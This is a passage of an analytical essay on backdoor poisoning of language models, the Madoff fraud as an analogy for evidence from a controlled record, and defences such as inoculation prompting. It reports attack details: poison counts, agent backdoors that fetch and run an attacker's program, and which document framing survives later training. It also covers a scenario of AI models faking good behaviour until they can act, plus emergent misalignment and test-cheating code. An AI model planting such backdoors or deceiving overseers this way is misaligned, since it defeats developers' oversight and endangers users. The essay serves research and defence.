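If the adversary cuts the poison from 1% of the class to 0.01%, the trigger must become 10 times stronger (√100) against the model with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times stronger (the fourth root of 100) against the model that learns features. This difference grows as the poison gets rarer. In a test on data modelled on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the model that learns features and 15% of the time against the linear one. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed in either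 case.

This supports the idea that a simpler learner is harder to attack, but the benefit is limited because the adversary can reach the same maximum success rate against the linear model by using a stronger trigger. Few people would give up feature learning to make triggers more conspicuous, since it is a large part of what makes neural networks useful. The exact exponents come from a single idealised neuron, but in experiments with ordinary networks, learning features also reduced the trigger strength needed at every poison fraction tested.

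### A few hundred documents among billions of words

Language models are a harder test for the argument, since they are very large and learn from text that anyone can post on the web. Researchers used to assume that an adversary had to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make large models hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, as is usual. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the output's perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 already means noticeably broken text.

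Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Training the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text made little difference.

Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. This time the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the adversary needed.

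Manoj and Blum's proof already suggested this, because the number of poisoned examples it requires doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. A learner that minimizes description length should behave similarly, since a fixed number of poisoned examples can justify the added length of a fixed exception. Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for the constant count, but it doesn't fully explain it, because their law depends on the poisoned *fraction*. Under that law, if the clean data grow twentyfold while the poison stays the same, the trigger must be about 2.1 times stronger in a model that learns features and 4.5 times stronger in one that doesn't. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with the same trigger throughout.

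Because the count is flat across model sizes, choosing a 600-million-parameter model over one with 13 billion for the sake of simplicity gives no extra protection against this attack. All of these models presumably had far more spare capacity than a gibberish trigger needs. They also had whatever simplicity bias ordinary training produces, so keeping the preference at its usual strength is evidently not enough to stop the attack.

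More demanding behaviour takes more poisoned examples to instil. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden tool call, which is a request to run an outside program. Over 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data. It became common from about 1,000. Again, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The clean examples kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. A plausible reason is that "always make the call" is a shorter rule than "make the call when the trigger appears", and only clean examples count against it. A model that misbehaves without the trigger is easy to catch, so a preference for the shorter rule would work against the adversary here.

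### Larger models and a more complex backdoor

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted in web text could survive a developer's later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens (word fragments), of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data in three further stages to turn it into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the adversary's server when the trigger appeared.

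One trigger was a string of rare characters that the adversary would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the adversary doing anything. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. They reasoned that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the adversary would need only one success. The headline success rates are therefore much higher than the rate for a single attempt.

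| Parameters | File-path trigger, at least once in 32 | File-path trigger, single attempt | Rare-string trigger, at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, and they hide wide variation. For the middle size, success with the file-path trigger ranged from 24% to 84%. Still, average success rose with model size for both triggers, and a 50.9% chance of success on a single attempt is alarming. On a standard set of ordinary requests, the agents never issued the command. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on general tests (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

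Later training on clean data did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. How the poisoned documents presented the rule mattered far more. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% success rate, while imitation conversations in which an agent followed the rule produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model something like a fact, which later training in tool use doesn't contradict.

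The 0.1% share used in this attack is roughly half a million documents. The attack failed in every run Hu and colleagues tried with 250 documents, the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of requests in the largest model, in a single training run. The constant of 250 was therefore measured for one simple behaviour, before any later training, and it would be a mistake to assume that 250 documents are enough for backdoors in general.

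The two pretraining studies seem to disagree about model size, which made no difference for Souly and colleagues but a large difference for Hu and colleagues. Perhaps even the smallest models in the first study had ample room for the gibberish rule, whereas the agent's backdoor in the second was complex enough, and had to last through enough further training, for the extra room to matter. Souly and colleagues also gave larger models more clean text, which could have hidden a modest effect of size, while Hu and colleagues kept the text the same. Either way, the second study fits the claim that spare capacity helps the adversary. It also means that the protection comes from using a smaller model, which developers generally don't want to do.

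### Whether a useful model can give up its spare capacity

A learner that rejects all exceptions will also reject true ones, such as irregular verbs or the name of a small town's mayor, which a language model may learn from a handful of pages. Manoj and Blum mention research suggesting that real data contain so many unusual cases that a model has to memorize some of them to do well on new inputs. Their own definition counts only irrelevant rules, which never affect ordinary data, so a model could in principle keep every useful exception and have no room for irrelevant ones. But a penalty on complexity applies to useful and irrelevant rules alike. If it is strong enough to remove a rule supported by 250 documents, it may well remove many facts that appear in fewer.

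Size is also only a rough guide to how much a model memorizes. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) notes that larger models generally memorize more, but that the training data matter too.

There is still a theoretical reason to want a more limited class of models. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a trigger while leaving it the same almost everywhere else, and a defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. They prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that is efficient to learn, in a standard technical sense. Using a cryptographic method of hiding how a program works, they also show that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Decision trees fall between these two cases,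 with defence easier than learning. The negative result concerns the worst case, where the attacker may alter the function itself, and someone who can only post documents on the web has much less control. But it does suggest that a class of models able to compute almost anything can also contain backdoors that no efficient defence can detect.

Defenders of simplicity can answer that regularization can constrain a model without making it smaller. In Manoj and Blum's example, the classifier keeps all its inputs and weights, and regularization limits only the overall size of the weights. Cinà and colleagues reduced a network's vulnerability by training it for fewer epochs, without removing any of it. *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) applies the idea to pre-trained language models by limiting how closely they fit new, possibly poisoned examples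 during training. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) adopts part of this advice, limiting training to 10 epochs for smaller models and 5 for large ones.

This is a good reply for fine-tuning, where the model already knows most of what it needs and the developer can stop early without losing much. It is less convincing for pretraining, because Hu and colleagues' models went through their text only once, so there were no repeated passes to cut. Their training also included weight decay, a standard form of regularization that keeps shrinking a model's parameters as it learns, and the models still learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German, but the speed depended on how they had planted it. In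 Hu and colleagues' study, later clean training did little to weaken the backdoor.

These results don't rule out a stronger penalty, because neither team varied the strength of regularization during pretraining. To test one, researchers would have to increase the strength step by step and see whether the model first loses the planted rule or the rare facts people want it to know.

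## Ponzi schemes and the case for using more evidence

A learner can also keep its preference for simplicity and apply it to more evidence. People who recommend this think the preference does most of its harm when applied to a small set of facts chosen by someone else. An investor who studies only a fraudster's record of returns is in that position. "The manager is skilled" may stop being the simplest explanation once the investor also has to explain how the stock market behaved, how similar funds did and why outsiders aren't allowed to see the accounts.

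### The figures a promoter chooses to show

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this case in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), a fictional dialogue about an investment company called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated. The company's Spokesperson says that everyone who invested with its founder, Bernie Bankman, got back 144% of their money after two years, a gain of 20% a year. The Spokesperson claims that expecting the same for the next investors is simple observation, and that anyone who expects something else must believe elaborate theories about Bankman's private motives and finances.

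An Epistemologist replies that both predictions need a theory, because past returns alone can't establish future ones. Nobody can directly observe whether Bankman is honest or dishonest, because the payments look the same whether he is investing well or paying earlier investors with later investors' deposits to attract more people. The figures are also selective, since they cover only the investors who withdrew their money.

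The Epistemologist concedes that 144% would be the best prediction for a person who had the list of past returns and no other data or knowledge of the world. Physicists have measured the same electron mass for a century, and they are right to expect it again next year because they know of no smaller parts inside the electron and no other facts that would suggest a change. Investors, however, know a great deal about people who handle other people's money, and "returns continue" is the simplest reading only of the figures the promoter chose to show.

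Yudkowsky wants the preference for simplicity to apply to the learner's whole model of the world, which should also make all the observations likely. The description length of a hypothesis is then only the number of bits it adds to what the learner already knows. A full account of a swindler's motives and methods would be very long, but most adults already know it, so adding that Bankman is a swindler takes few bits. The explanation that he is honest also adds bits, because managers who really earn 20% every year without fail are rare.

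His Epistemologist doubts that anyone can decide whether to trust the company by counting the bytes of a computer program, and thinks people have to argue about which kinds of funds are common in their world. This is mostly an objection to applying formal simplicity priors to too little data, rather than to the priors themselves. But nobody can write down their whole model of the world, and the dialogue doesn't explain how to weigh general knowledge about swindlers against a long and excellent record. To do that, one needs to know how much evidence a record of returns contains.

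### How to manufacture a good record

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) worked this out exactly for one kind of deception. They imagine a man named Oz who has no investment skill and opens a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool, with $100 million of other people's money.

Oz first picks an event that traders give a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as an unusually large rise in share prices. He sells contracts that pay $1 million if it happens and nothing if it doesn't, charging their expected value of $100,000 each. He puts the proceeds and the original $100 million into one-year government bills that pay 4%, so that he can always pay what he owes. This is enough to cover about 111 contracts, because $100 million plus 111 × $100,000 is about $111 million.

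There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen. In that case, Oz owes nothing, and his $111.1 million has grown to about $115.5 million, a gross return of 15.5%. If the event does happen, he owes $111 million and his investors are left with about $4.5 million. Averaged over both outcomes, the fund earns roughly what government bills earn.

Oz charges the customary fees of 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the 4% benchmark. He can expect to make more than $19 million over five years, after accounting for the chance of a crash. The chance of five years without a crash is 0.9^5, or 59%, and if he then closes the fund, he may never be found out.

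Foster and Young don't think many real managers are this blatant. A subtler method is to sell insurance against sharp market falls, which brings in steady income until one happens. They mention research showing that many share-based funds have this pattern of returns, though it doesn't prove that the managers intend to deceive, since some may believe they have skill.

The general result concerns excess-return factors. The factor x for a year is the fund's growth divided by the benchmark's growth, so in a good year Oz's factor is 115.5/104, or 1.111. Foster and Young prove that a manager with no skill can produce any series of factors x₁, x₂, …, x_T, each at least 1, with probability

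1 / (x₁ · x₂ · … · x_T)

The proof repeats Oz's trick with different odds. In year t the manager sells fully covered contracts on an event whose probability is 1 − 1/x_t. If the event doesn't happen, which has probability 1/x_t, the fund grows by the factor x_t relative to the benchmark. If it does happen, the fund loses everything. The average factor is therefore 1, as expected for a manager with no skill. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives the formula. The manager doesn't need to know how a skilled person would have earned the same returns.

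### How much a record of returns can prove

The theorem puts a limit on what an investor can learn from returns alone. Consider two hypotheses about a manager with the record x₁, …, x_T. If the manager is so skilled that this record was certain, the record has probability 1. If the manager is an unskilled mimic who set out to produce this record, it has probability 1/(x₁ · … · x_T). By Bayes' rule, the investor multiplies the odds they started with by the ratio of these probabilities:

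odds on skill after the record = odds before × (x₁ · x₂ · … · x_T)

The multiplier can't be any larger, since no hypothesis can give the record a probability above 1. It will usually be smaller, because a manager with real skill still has some bad luck. (The limit assumes that the mimic aimed at this particular record. Against mimics who would have aimed at something else, the record counts for more, but a mimic has every reason to aim at whatever investors admire.)

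Ten perfect years at Oz's rate of 1.111 per year multiply the odds that a manager has real skill by about 2.9. Suppose an investor initially thinks that one such manager in ten has real skill, or odds of 1 to 9. After ten perfect years the odds are 2.9 to 9, and the probability of skill has risen from 10% to only about 24%. It would take 21 perfect years to reach even odds and 49 to reach a probability of 95%.

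Other rates of return give similar results. Foster and Young calculated the survival chances below, and the last two columns follow from the formula.

| Excess return per year | Chance that a mimic survives ten years | Largest possible multiplier after ten years | Probability of skill, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 3% | 74% | 1.3 | 13% |
| 5% | 61% | 1.6 | 15% |
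| 10% | 39% | 2.6 | 22% |
| 20% | 16% | 6.2 | 41% |

A multiplier of 2.9 corresponds to about 1.5 bits, so ten years of Oz's returns can make up for only that much extra description length in the hypothesis that he is skilled. Most people would guess that a decade of unbroken success counts for far more.

More frequent reports don't help either. If Oz reported every day, the investor would have 3,650 figures instead of ten, but the daily factors would multiply to the same total and the chance of faking all of them would be the same. So "use more evidence" has to mean using a different kind of evidence, not just collecting more data.

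Standard statistical tests can badly underestimate a risk that hasn't yet affected a fund's returns. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) constructs a fund that held a broad basket of American shares and gained an extra 2% every six months from a bet with about a 2% chance of bankrupting it. The usual test of whether a fund beats the market estimates risk from the past variation in its returns. Because this fund hadn't yet gone bankrupt, its returns didn't reflect that risk, and the test showed its superiority to be significant at a level below 0.00001.

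The test Foster and colleagues propose allows for a hidden disaster. If a manager has no skill, the fund's value relative to the market averages 1, so it can reach 20 or more at most 5% of the time. A fund therefore has to outgrow the market twentyfold before an investor can reject luck and mimicry at the 5% level. The constructed fund had a p-value of 0.14, too high to reject either. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, had a p-value of 0.013 over 34 years, and 0.00095 on a more powerful version of the test. But Foster and colleagues had picked Berkshire because it was famous for doing well. If it is the best of 500 shares, correcting for that selection raises the 0.00095 to 0.475, which is not evidence of skill. Investors face the same problem whenever they hear only about the winners.

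Requiring managers to stake some money doesn't reliably separate skilled managers from mimics. Suppose a manager must put up a deposit D and forfeits it if the fund crashes, and let X be the total growth factor of a successful record. A skilled manager could have invested D privately and gained D(X − 1), so the fee F has to be larger than that to attract one. A mimic collects F with probability 1/X and loses D with probability 1 − 1/X, and so expects a profit if F/X > D(1 − 1/X), which rearranges to the same condition, F > D(X − 1). Any deposit large enough to keep out mimics who don't mind risk therefore also keeps out every skilled manager. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that no pay scheme can separate the two on returns alone. Delaying bonuses or taking them back later doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see what the manager owns and how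 they trade.

### When the returns are fictitious

Oz at least runs a risk. Each year there is a 10% chance that his investors discover the truth. Someone running a Ponzi scheme makes up the returns, so a bad year in the market need not appear in the record at all. As long as new deposits cover withdrawals, the probability of an excellent record is close to 1 whether the manager is a genius or a Ponzi operator. The multiplier is then about 1, and an investor who started at 10% is still at 10% after ten years. (Such an investor can still limit the worst possible loss, for instance by putting in only a little, but can't learn from the returns whom to trust.)

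Many victims also join near the end, when the scheme's record is longest and looks best. One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue proposed a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Another reader objected that investment schemes grow exponentially, so a person is more likely to come across one near its peak than at a random time. If the number of investors doubles every year, about half of them joined in the final year.

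A fictitious record can even be evidence against skill. Honest managers have bad months, but a fraudster doesn't have to report any. If a record is smoother than real investing could make it, fraud explains it better than skill does. A smoother record also has a simpler pattern, though, so an investor who looks only at the pattern will find it more convincing.

### The record that Bernard Madoff reported

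Bernard Madoff had chaired the NASDAQ stock exchange and ran a large, respected trading firm. In December 2008 he confessed that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme. *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) analysed almost 18 years of monthly returns from Fairfield Sentry, a fund that collected investors' money and passed it to Madoff.

Fairfield's average return was 10.59% a year, only about one percentage point more than the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. But Fairfield's returns varied much less. The standard deviation of its annual returns was 2.45%, compared with 14.28% for the index. On a chart, the fund's value is almost a straight line.

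Madoff said he used a "split-strike conversion". In this strategy, the manager buys shares in a basket of large companies, along with options that limit losses by paying out if the index those companies belong to falls below a chosen level. The manager pays for these options by selling other options on the index, which give away any gains above a higher level. Between the two levels, the portfolio should rise and fall with the market.

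Others who used the same strategy got very different results. Bernard and Boyle simulated it on real market data and found a standard deviation of 10.72%, more than four times what Fairfield reported. The simulated return was 11.68% a year, but only with option prices favorable to the strategy. More realistic prices lowered the return by about five percentage points.

They also calculated the Sharpe ratio the strategy can achieve in theory. This is the return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation, so a high ratio means a large return for little risk. For plausible market conditions, with the two option levels equally far from the current price, the strategy's ratio has to lie between about 0.24 and 0.31. Fairfield's was 2.47. The limits depend on the assumed conditions, and the flattering simulation reached 0.657, but no reasonable change in the assumptions would raise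 the upper limit to 2.47.

### Facts from outside the record

Harry Markopolos worked at a firm that had sold a product similar to Madoff's, and its marketing department wanted him to copy Madoff's results. He couldn't, and in 2001 he sent notes explaining why he thought nobody could to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms.

The market fell in 26 of 87 months, while Madoff reported losses in only three. In August 1998, when the S&P 500 fell 14.58%, he reported a gain of 0.30%. By a rough calculation, if an honest fund with this strategy lost money in one month out of five, less often than the market, and the months were independent, the chance of three or fewer losses in 87 months would be about 1 in 140,000, whereas someone making up the figures could report any number of losses.

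Markopolos also pointed to a correlation with the market of only 0.06, for a fund that supposedly owned a basket of the market's largest shares. This argument is weaker than he made it sound, because Bernard and Boyle give 0.06 as the fund's beta, the amount it moved for each 1% move in the market, and put the correlation at 0.3. *The rat without tail* reports that Markopolos later told Congress he would have expected a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, which just includes that figure. However, the correlation in Bernard and Boyle's model is always above 0.73, so even 0.3 is far too low.

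His argument about options is more striking because it doesn't depend on any model of returns. The strategy requires options on as much stock as the fund owns, and Madoff was managing $3 billion to $7 billion, or more. On one day in May 2000, all the relevant call options open on the Chicago exchange covered $7.9 billion of stock. Madoff would have needed between 38% and nearly 90% of them, and other traders would have noticed.

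The doubts were public by May 2001, when Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001) reported the questions of more than a dozen finance professionals, along with Madoff's answers. According to the fund's material, he traded almost all of his options privately instead of on an exchange. He said that nobody else could match his results because they lacked his technology and his flow of customer orders, and that he let other firms keep the performance fees because he didn't want to deal with investors. He wouldn't explain how he managed risk, saying he was "not interested in educating the world on our strategy".

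Each answer was possible, but each lengthened the explanation that Madoff was honest. "Madoff is skilled" now had to include unknown trading partners willing to take the other side of billions of dollars of his options, a method that worked in crashes, and a generosity about fees that is unusual in finance. Markopolos had also heard that Madoff let only his brother audit the returns. "Madoff isn't trading" explains all of this without additions. An investor who still preferred simple explanations, but considered all these facts together, would have switched to this explanation.

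These facts still didn't prove a Ponzi scheme. Markopolos gave the SEC three possibilities: Madoff was extraordinarily talented or lucky, the returns were real but came from something other than the stated strategy, or the whole fund was a fraud. The second was plausible because a firm that handles customers' orders can profit illegally by trading just ahead of them. Evidence that the stated strategy couldn't produce the returns didn't show whether Madoff was trading dishonestly or not trading at all.

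### Evidence that Madoff didn't control

Trading records could tell them apart. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the SEC's Inspector General, describes how the agency repeatedly came close to checking those records. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints and carried out two investigations and three examinations, but it never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

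In 1992 the staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of securities holdings, but they got them from Madoff rather than from the company. In a later examination, the staff drafted a request for independent trading data but didn't send it because going through the data would have taken too long. When an official in another examination asked a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for his trades, it replied that the account had shown no activity in the period, and nobody followed this up. The staff in both later examinations concentrated on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers, taking for granted that he was trading.

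In 2006 Madoff gave the SEC his account number at the Depository Trust Company and assumed that one telephone call there would expose him. "I thought it was the end, game over," he said later, as ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* reports. The SEC never made the call. A senior SEC examiner quoted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* explained that examiners go to an outsider because a person who is stealing money won't hesitate to create false records.

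For an investor, ten more years of statements from Madoff would have had a multiplier of about 1. An empty account at the clearing company would have been nearly impossible if he had been trading billions in shares. One piece of evidence that the adversary can't write is worth more than any amount that he can. (For someone training a neural network, checking where each example came from plays a similar part.)

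Evidence that seems independent can come from the same source. Kotz found that the SEC's examinations reassured people who were unsure about investing, and that Madoff mentioned them when potential clients hesitated. Investors took the SEC's failure to find anything wrong as separate confirmation. But the SEC had mostly asked Madoff questions and accepted his answers, so its conclusion, like the monthly statements, depended on what he told them.

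Kotz also found that some private firms with no power to demand documents had concluded from the same warning signs that investing with Madoff was unwise. But the scheme lasted until Madoff confessed, and Bernard and Boyle think it would probably have continued if the financial crisis had not happened. More evidence helps only a learner who collects it. A London fund invested more than $200 million because the returns were so steady, even though Madoff had forbidden it to send in auditors.

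### Whether a hidden schemer can explain anything

The Spokesperson in Yudkowsky's dialogue has a better argument than the one about past returns, which is that the sceptic's theory looks unscientific because it fits every outcome. If Bankman pays investors, the sceptic says he is luring in more of them, and if he stops, the sceptic says that this was the plan all along. The Epistemologist can't say whether the company will collapse within two years, while the Spokesperson's theory makes a definite prediction that could turn out wrong.

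Yudkowsky replies that being easy to refute is convenient in a theory but doesn't make it probable. For example, a single toss that lands tails disproves the belief that a coin will always land heads, while no result can strictly refute the belief that the coin is fair. This difference is no reason to assume that every coin has two heads.

The fair-coin theory gives heads only a 50% chance, so each time the coin lands heads, the odds in favour of "always heads" double. After ten heads in a row, they have grown by a factor of 1,024. Similarly, if a sceptic gives Bankman's company a 50% chance of collapsing within two years and it survives, the odds in favour of honesty should double. A Ponzi scheme with plenty of new money is unlikely to collapse soon, so another good year changes the odds very little. It is then hard to test the suspicion by waiting for returns, but other observations can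 test it much faster.

The starting probability of fraud should depend on how common fraudsters with such a record are compared with managers who could really earn it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one manager in 1,000 is a fraudster who would report returns like these and one in 10,000 could achieve them. Fraud is then rare, but still ten times as likely as the alternative. An investor who reasons only that most managers are honest ignores how few could earn such returns.

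The difficulty is choosing which cases to count. A commenter on the dialogue, Said Achmiz, thought the Epistemologist had made the matter far too complicated. Achmiz argued that people who offer wonderful deals have usually been cheats, so by the Spokesperson's own principle that the future resembles the past, this one probably is too. Another reader answered that the principle alone doesn't determine whether to compare Bankman's next client with his past clients or Bankman with other people who offer wonderful deals. Achmiz thought common sense made the choice easy. It probably does for an offer like Bankman's, but the choice is harder for something with few precedents. Even in Bankman's case, past payments don't settle the question, because the second comparison is also reasonable.

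Several observations would have counted heavily against the suspicion of Madoff:

- matching records of his trades at the clearing company
- trading partners who confirmed that they held the other side of his options
- losses in the months when his stated strategy should have lost money
- a clean report from an auditor he hadn't chosen

A determined sceptic could still have said that the clearing company was part of the plot, but this makes the hypothesis more complex. If we expect a clearing company to join such a fraud one time in 1,000, including it adds about 10 bits, and including the trading partners and the auditor adds more. A schemer can explain any data only if we can add accomplices without counting these bits. The same applies to the unknown trading partners that Madoff's defenders assumed. So the objection is right about a suspicion whose complexity nobody will count, but it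 doesn't justify ignoring hidden motives altogether.

### AI systems that behave well while people watch

The dialogue ends up being about artificial intelligence. Suppose somebody argues that AI models have been pleasant to their users and haven't tried to destroy humanity, so more capable models will be pleasant too. Yudkowsky regards this as the Spokesperson's argument again, and he sketches five stages to show why the pattern might break:

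1. The first models are too simple to consider harming anyone, so their good behaviour hides nothing.
2. Later ones sometimes talk openly about harmful plans, and the companies train them to stop talking that way.
3. More capable models have goals of their own, but training can still suppress the visible signs.
4. Models then understand what their developers want to see, and show it to them.
5. Finally a model calculates that it would win, and acts.

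In the fourth stage, good behaviour is nearly as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, just as good returns are nearly as likely from a Ponzi scheme as from an honest fund. Part of the worry applies even if the model isn't scheming. If a company trains a model never to make alarming statements, the company has arranged the evidence, and their absence reveals little about what the model would otherwise do.

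Many readers disliked this part. Some said Yudkowsky had given his opponents a foolish argument that few serious people make. One pointed out that a real empiricist would consider all the evidence, including typical rates of return and the history of fraud, and would easily conclude that Bankman was running a Ponzi scheme. That is a fair complaint about the characters, but it supports the view that a learner should use more evidence.

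A more substantial reply came from a reader who thought the dialogue's first sections were very good and its section on AI quite bad. The reader argued that if today's systems are fairly easy to steer, and the steering carries over well to new situations, that is some evidence that later systems will be easier to steer too. If training instead kept failing and models constantly found ways to cheat it, people would rightly be more worried, so success has to be a reason to worry less.

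This is correct as a matter of probability, though Yudkowsky's comparison with Bankman tends to obscure it. It doesn't settle how much less to worry. Success with models too simple to deceive anyone is informative about how training shapes a model, because those models can't be faking good behavior. Applying this result to models that could deceive requires assuming that training works the same way on both. Success with a model that might already be deceptive doesn't require that assumption, but it is weaker evidence to begin with.

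*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also makes the charge of unfalsifiability against Yudkowsky's wider case. It objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares, relies on parables and presents no theory that data could refute. The charge has more force here than it had against Madoff's accusers, who could name a telephone call that could have proved them wrong and could use the long history of financial fraud to estimate how likely they were to be right. There is no comparable history of AI systems more capable than people.

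There is no obvious outside record of a model's intentions, as there was of trades at the clearing company in Madoff's case. Unlike Madoff's clients, developers can choose the tests and examine the system itself. But a test of behaviour can separate a trustworthy model from a scheming one only if the model can't tell the test from ordinary use. If it can, passing more tests of the same kind adds little evidence that the model is trustworthy, just as another year of Madoff's statements added little evidence that his returns were real.

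## Changing the training data instead of the learner

Unlike Madoff's clients, who had to take his statements as he wrote them, a developer who trains a model on other people's data can alter the data first. People who recommend this see nothing wrong with the preference for simplicity. They think a learner that adopts a false rule because it is the shortest available has reasoned well from bad data, so the developer should change the data until the intended rule is the shortest again.

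Changing the training data avoids the drawbacks of a weaker or stronger preference for simplicity, and it can work where there is no outside evidence to collect. The developer can make the false rule predict worse, so that it no longer saves any bits of description length. They can also let something temporary account for the bad examples, such as an instruction in the prompt or a disposable part of the network, so that the model gains little by learning the false rule itself.

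### Why a narrow lesson can become a general trait

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of bad data can make it behave badly in other areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models fine-tuned only to write code with security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

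A preference for simplicity would explain this. The flawed code fits both the rule "write insecure code, but be helpful and honest about everything else" and the rule "behave badly". The second rule is simpler because it needs no exception, and nothing in a data set containing only code counts against it. A model trained on much of the web has presumably learned what malicious characters are like, so it would need only a small adjustment to imitate one.

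The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run to steer it towards other solutions. They found no strong runs that fit the training data equally well and behaved better in general. We would expect this if the narrow rule is harder to reach, but a better search might still find such a run. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause contested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends on seemingly minor properties of the data. A few good examples appeared to fix misaligned models almost at once, but much of the improvement came from differences in response length.

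### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a model adopts a bad trait because the trait is the simplest explanation of its training examples, the developer can supply a simpler one. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, and leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published the idea in the same month, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

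Some invented numbers show why it might work. Suppose adding a bad trait to a model takes 2,000 bits, and encoding each of 1,000 bad answers takes 10 bits more without the trait than with it. Learning the trait then saves 10,000 bits on the answers, far more than the 2,000 it adds. Now suppose every prompt includes "give a bad answer". The original model already expects a bad answer after such a request, so the difference might fall to 1 bit per answer. The trait would then save only 1,000 bits, less than the 2,000 it adds, so a learner that prefers the shorter total description would not learn it. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

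The simplest test used maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training on these, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often used Spanish but not capitals. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, and nobody has explained why.

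The instruction has to describe the behaviour. In the insecure-code setting, a near copy of a working instruction that left out the flaws in the code did nothing. In another test, the researchers first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob." then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it hadn't done before the model learned about Bob. (A parallel test with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.)

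Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three data sets, and the models still learned the narrow task in each. One data set contained nothing harmful, only answers expressing odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It is strange that such answers cause misalignment, and even stranger that an instruction about malice reduces it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats these answers as signs of some ill intent.

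They also tried the method on a backdoor. Their data set had 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the prompt and 6,000 of secure code without it. During training, they gave the model an instruction saying that it was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token". This largely disabled the trigger, although the instruction didn't name it or mark which examples were poisoned. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective. So the defender needs to know what kind of attack to expect, but not its details.

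Wichers and colleagues tested a case closer to a planted shortcut. They selected restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning the ambiance had a high score and every other review had a low one, then trained a model to predict the scores. A model that relied on the shortcut did badly on test reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. Naming the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

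In another experiment, every training example was a programming answer that cheated by returning the one value the visible test checked for. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems honestly than it had before training. It had presumably learned from the cheating answers how to lay out code and follow a request, without learning to cheat.

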